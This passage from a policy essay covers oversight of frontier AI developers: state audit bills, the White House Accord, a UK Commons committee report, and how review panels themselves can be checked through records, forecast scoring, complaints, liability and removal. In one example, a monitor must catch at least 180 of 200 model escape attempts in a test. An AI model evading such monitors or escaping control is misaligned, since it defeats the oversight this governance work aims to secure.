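The audit requirement also raises the question of who is competent to do the work. Bramwell objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) that the law describes a profession that does not exist. TechNet, an industry group, told legislators that private auditors would make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The critics' concern about standards is reasonable, but auditors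 and regulators have until 2028 to write them.

Two California bills from 2025, described here as they stood that year, dealt more directly with reviewers' accountability. SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems, and withdraw the designation if they did the job badly. Developers with a certificate would have gained a defence in some injury lawsuits. This would have given companies a strong reason to seek outside review, but also to look for a lenient reviewer. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, to which the public could report misconduct. Legislators often rewrite bills before passing them, so both are more useful as designs than as a guide to current duties.

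#### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that it had agreed under the Accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. A company that has made such a promise publicly will find it embarrassing to refuse all outside scrutiny, but the Accord can't force it to accept a finding.

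#### The House of Commons report

Britain had no law on frontier AI safety when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) appeared on 18 November. The committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims. It praised UK AISI, which tests models with the companies' voluntary cooperation, but warned that such cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree in their assessments. Neither has to explain the disagreement publicly.

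The Society for Computers & Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that a Commons select committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit deployment. Developers of high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

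This division of labour helps advisers because scientists who can't stop a model themselves can say "we don't know" without automatically causing a ban. The regulator then has to decide what to do about the uncertainty. It might ignore the scientists, though, so it should also have to reply to them publicly. The committee also wants the public to know who sets the limits, what evidence they use, and what right there is to challenge them.

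### Who checks the panel?

A panel that demands reasons from a company should expect others to examine its own. It should keep a record of the evidence it received, its requests for more, each member's estimates and any changes it made after the company saw a draft. Most of this can stay confidential for a time, but an outside reviewer should be able to read it after an incident. Homewood and colleagues warn that joint reviews can make it unclear who is accountable, so if several organisations share the work, the record should show who was responsible for each finding.

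#### Checking judgements against events

Later events can show whether a panel's estimates were accurate, but this takes many cases. Suppose a panel puts the risk of a serious incident at 5% in each of 20 separate decisions. It should expect about one incident. If there are four or more, either the panel was unlucky or its estimates were too low. If the estimates were right, the chance of four or more incidents would be only about 1.6%.

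A clean record is much weaker evidence. If the panel had put the risk of each decision at 1% and was right, there would be an 82% chance of no incidents in 20 decisions. If the true risk were 5%, the chance would still be 36%. Twenty decisions without an incident therefore favour the panel's estimate over the 5% figure by only a little more than two to one. These figures assume that the decisions are independent, which they would not be if the panel overlooked the same flaw every time.

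When a company follows advice to stay paused, there is also no outcome to check, since nobody learns what the model would have done. It is better to score smaller predictions whose results will be known whatever the company decides. The imagined opinion, for example, required the monitor to catch at least 180 of 200 escapes in a new test. Each member could have estimated the monitor's chance of passing, and the result would have arrived before the run began. A panel could collect dozens of such predictions in a year.

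Later events will not expose every mistake, so someone should also repeat a sample of the panel's checks, as engineers did with the auditors' readings in Gujarat. In 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, the United States created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. In 2023, its inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support some part of its opinion. Inspectors tend to pick riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. But these auditors were professionals with detailed standards and a regulator, both of which panels in frontier AI lack, and there is little reason to think the panels make fewer mistakes.

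#### Complaints, liability and removal

The developer should be able to complain if the panel makes factual errors or leaks information. Leaks are a reasonable worry, because Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Employees and outsiders also need a way to complain, because a developer is unlikely to object to a panel that was too lenient. An outside body, such as the one that appoints the panel, should handle complaints and publish the outcomes.

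Legal liability is harder to get right. If members could lose their homes over an honest mistake, many good experts would refuse to serve and the rest would add too many caveats to their advice. The seismologists in L'Aquila spent two years appealing against manslaughter convictions, which would make many experts hesitate to advise on a catastrophe. But complete immunity would protect a member who signed without reading the evidence, as QinetiQ did with the Nimrod safety case. A reasonable compromise is to protect honest judgements and hold members liable for knowingly false statements, hidden conflicts of interest and claims to have examined material they never opened.

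The same distinction applies to removing members. The outside body should be able to dismiss a member who leaks secrets, conceals shares in the developer or repeatedly fails to read the evidence. It should publish its reasons and let the member reply. A poor forecasting record over many predictions might justify not renewing a member's term, but one mistaken opinion should not, or members will be afraid to give the developer an unwelcome answer.
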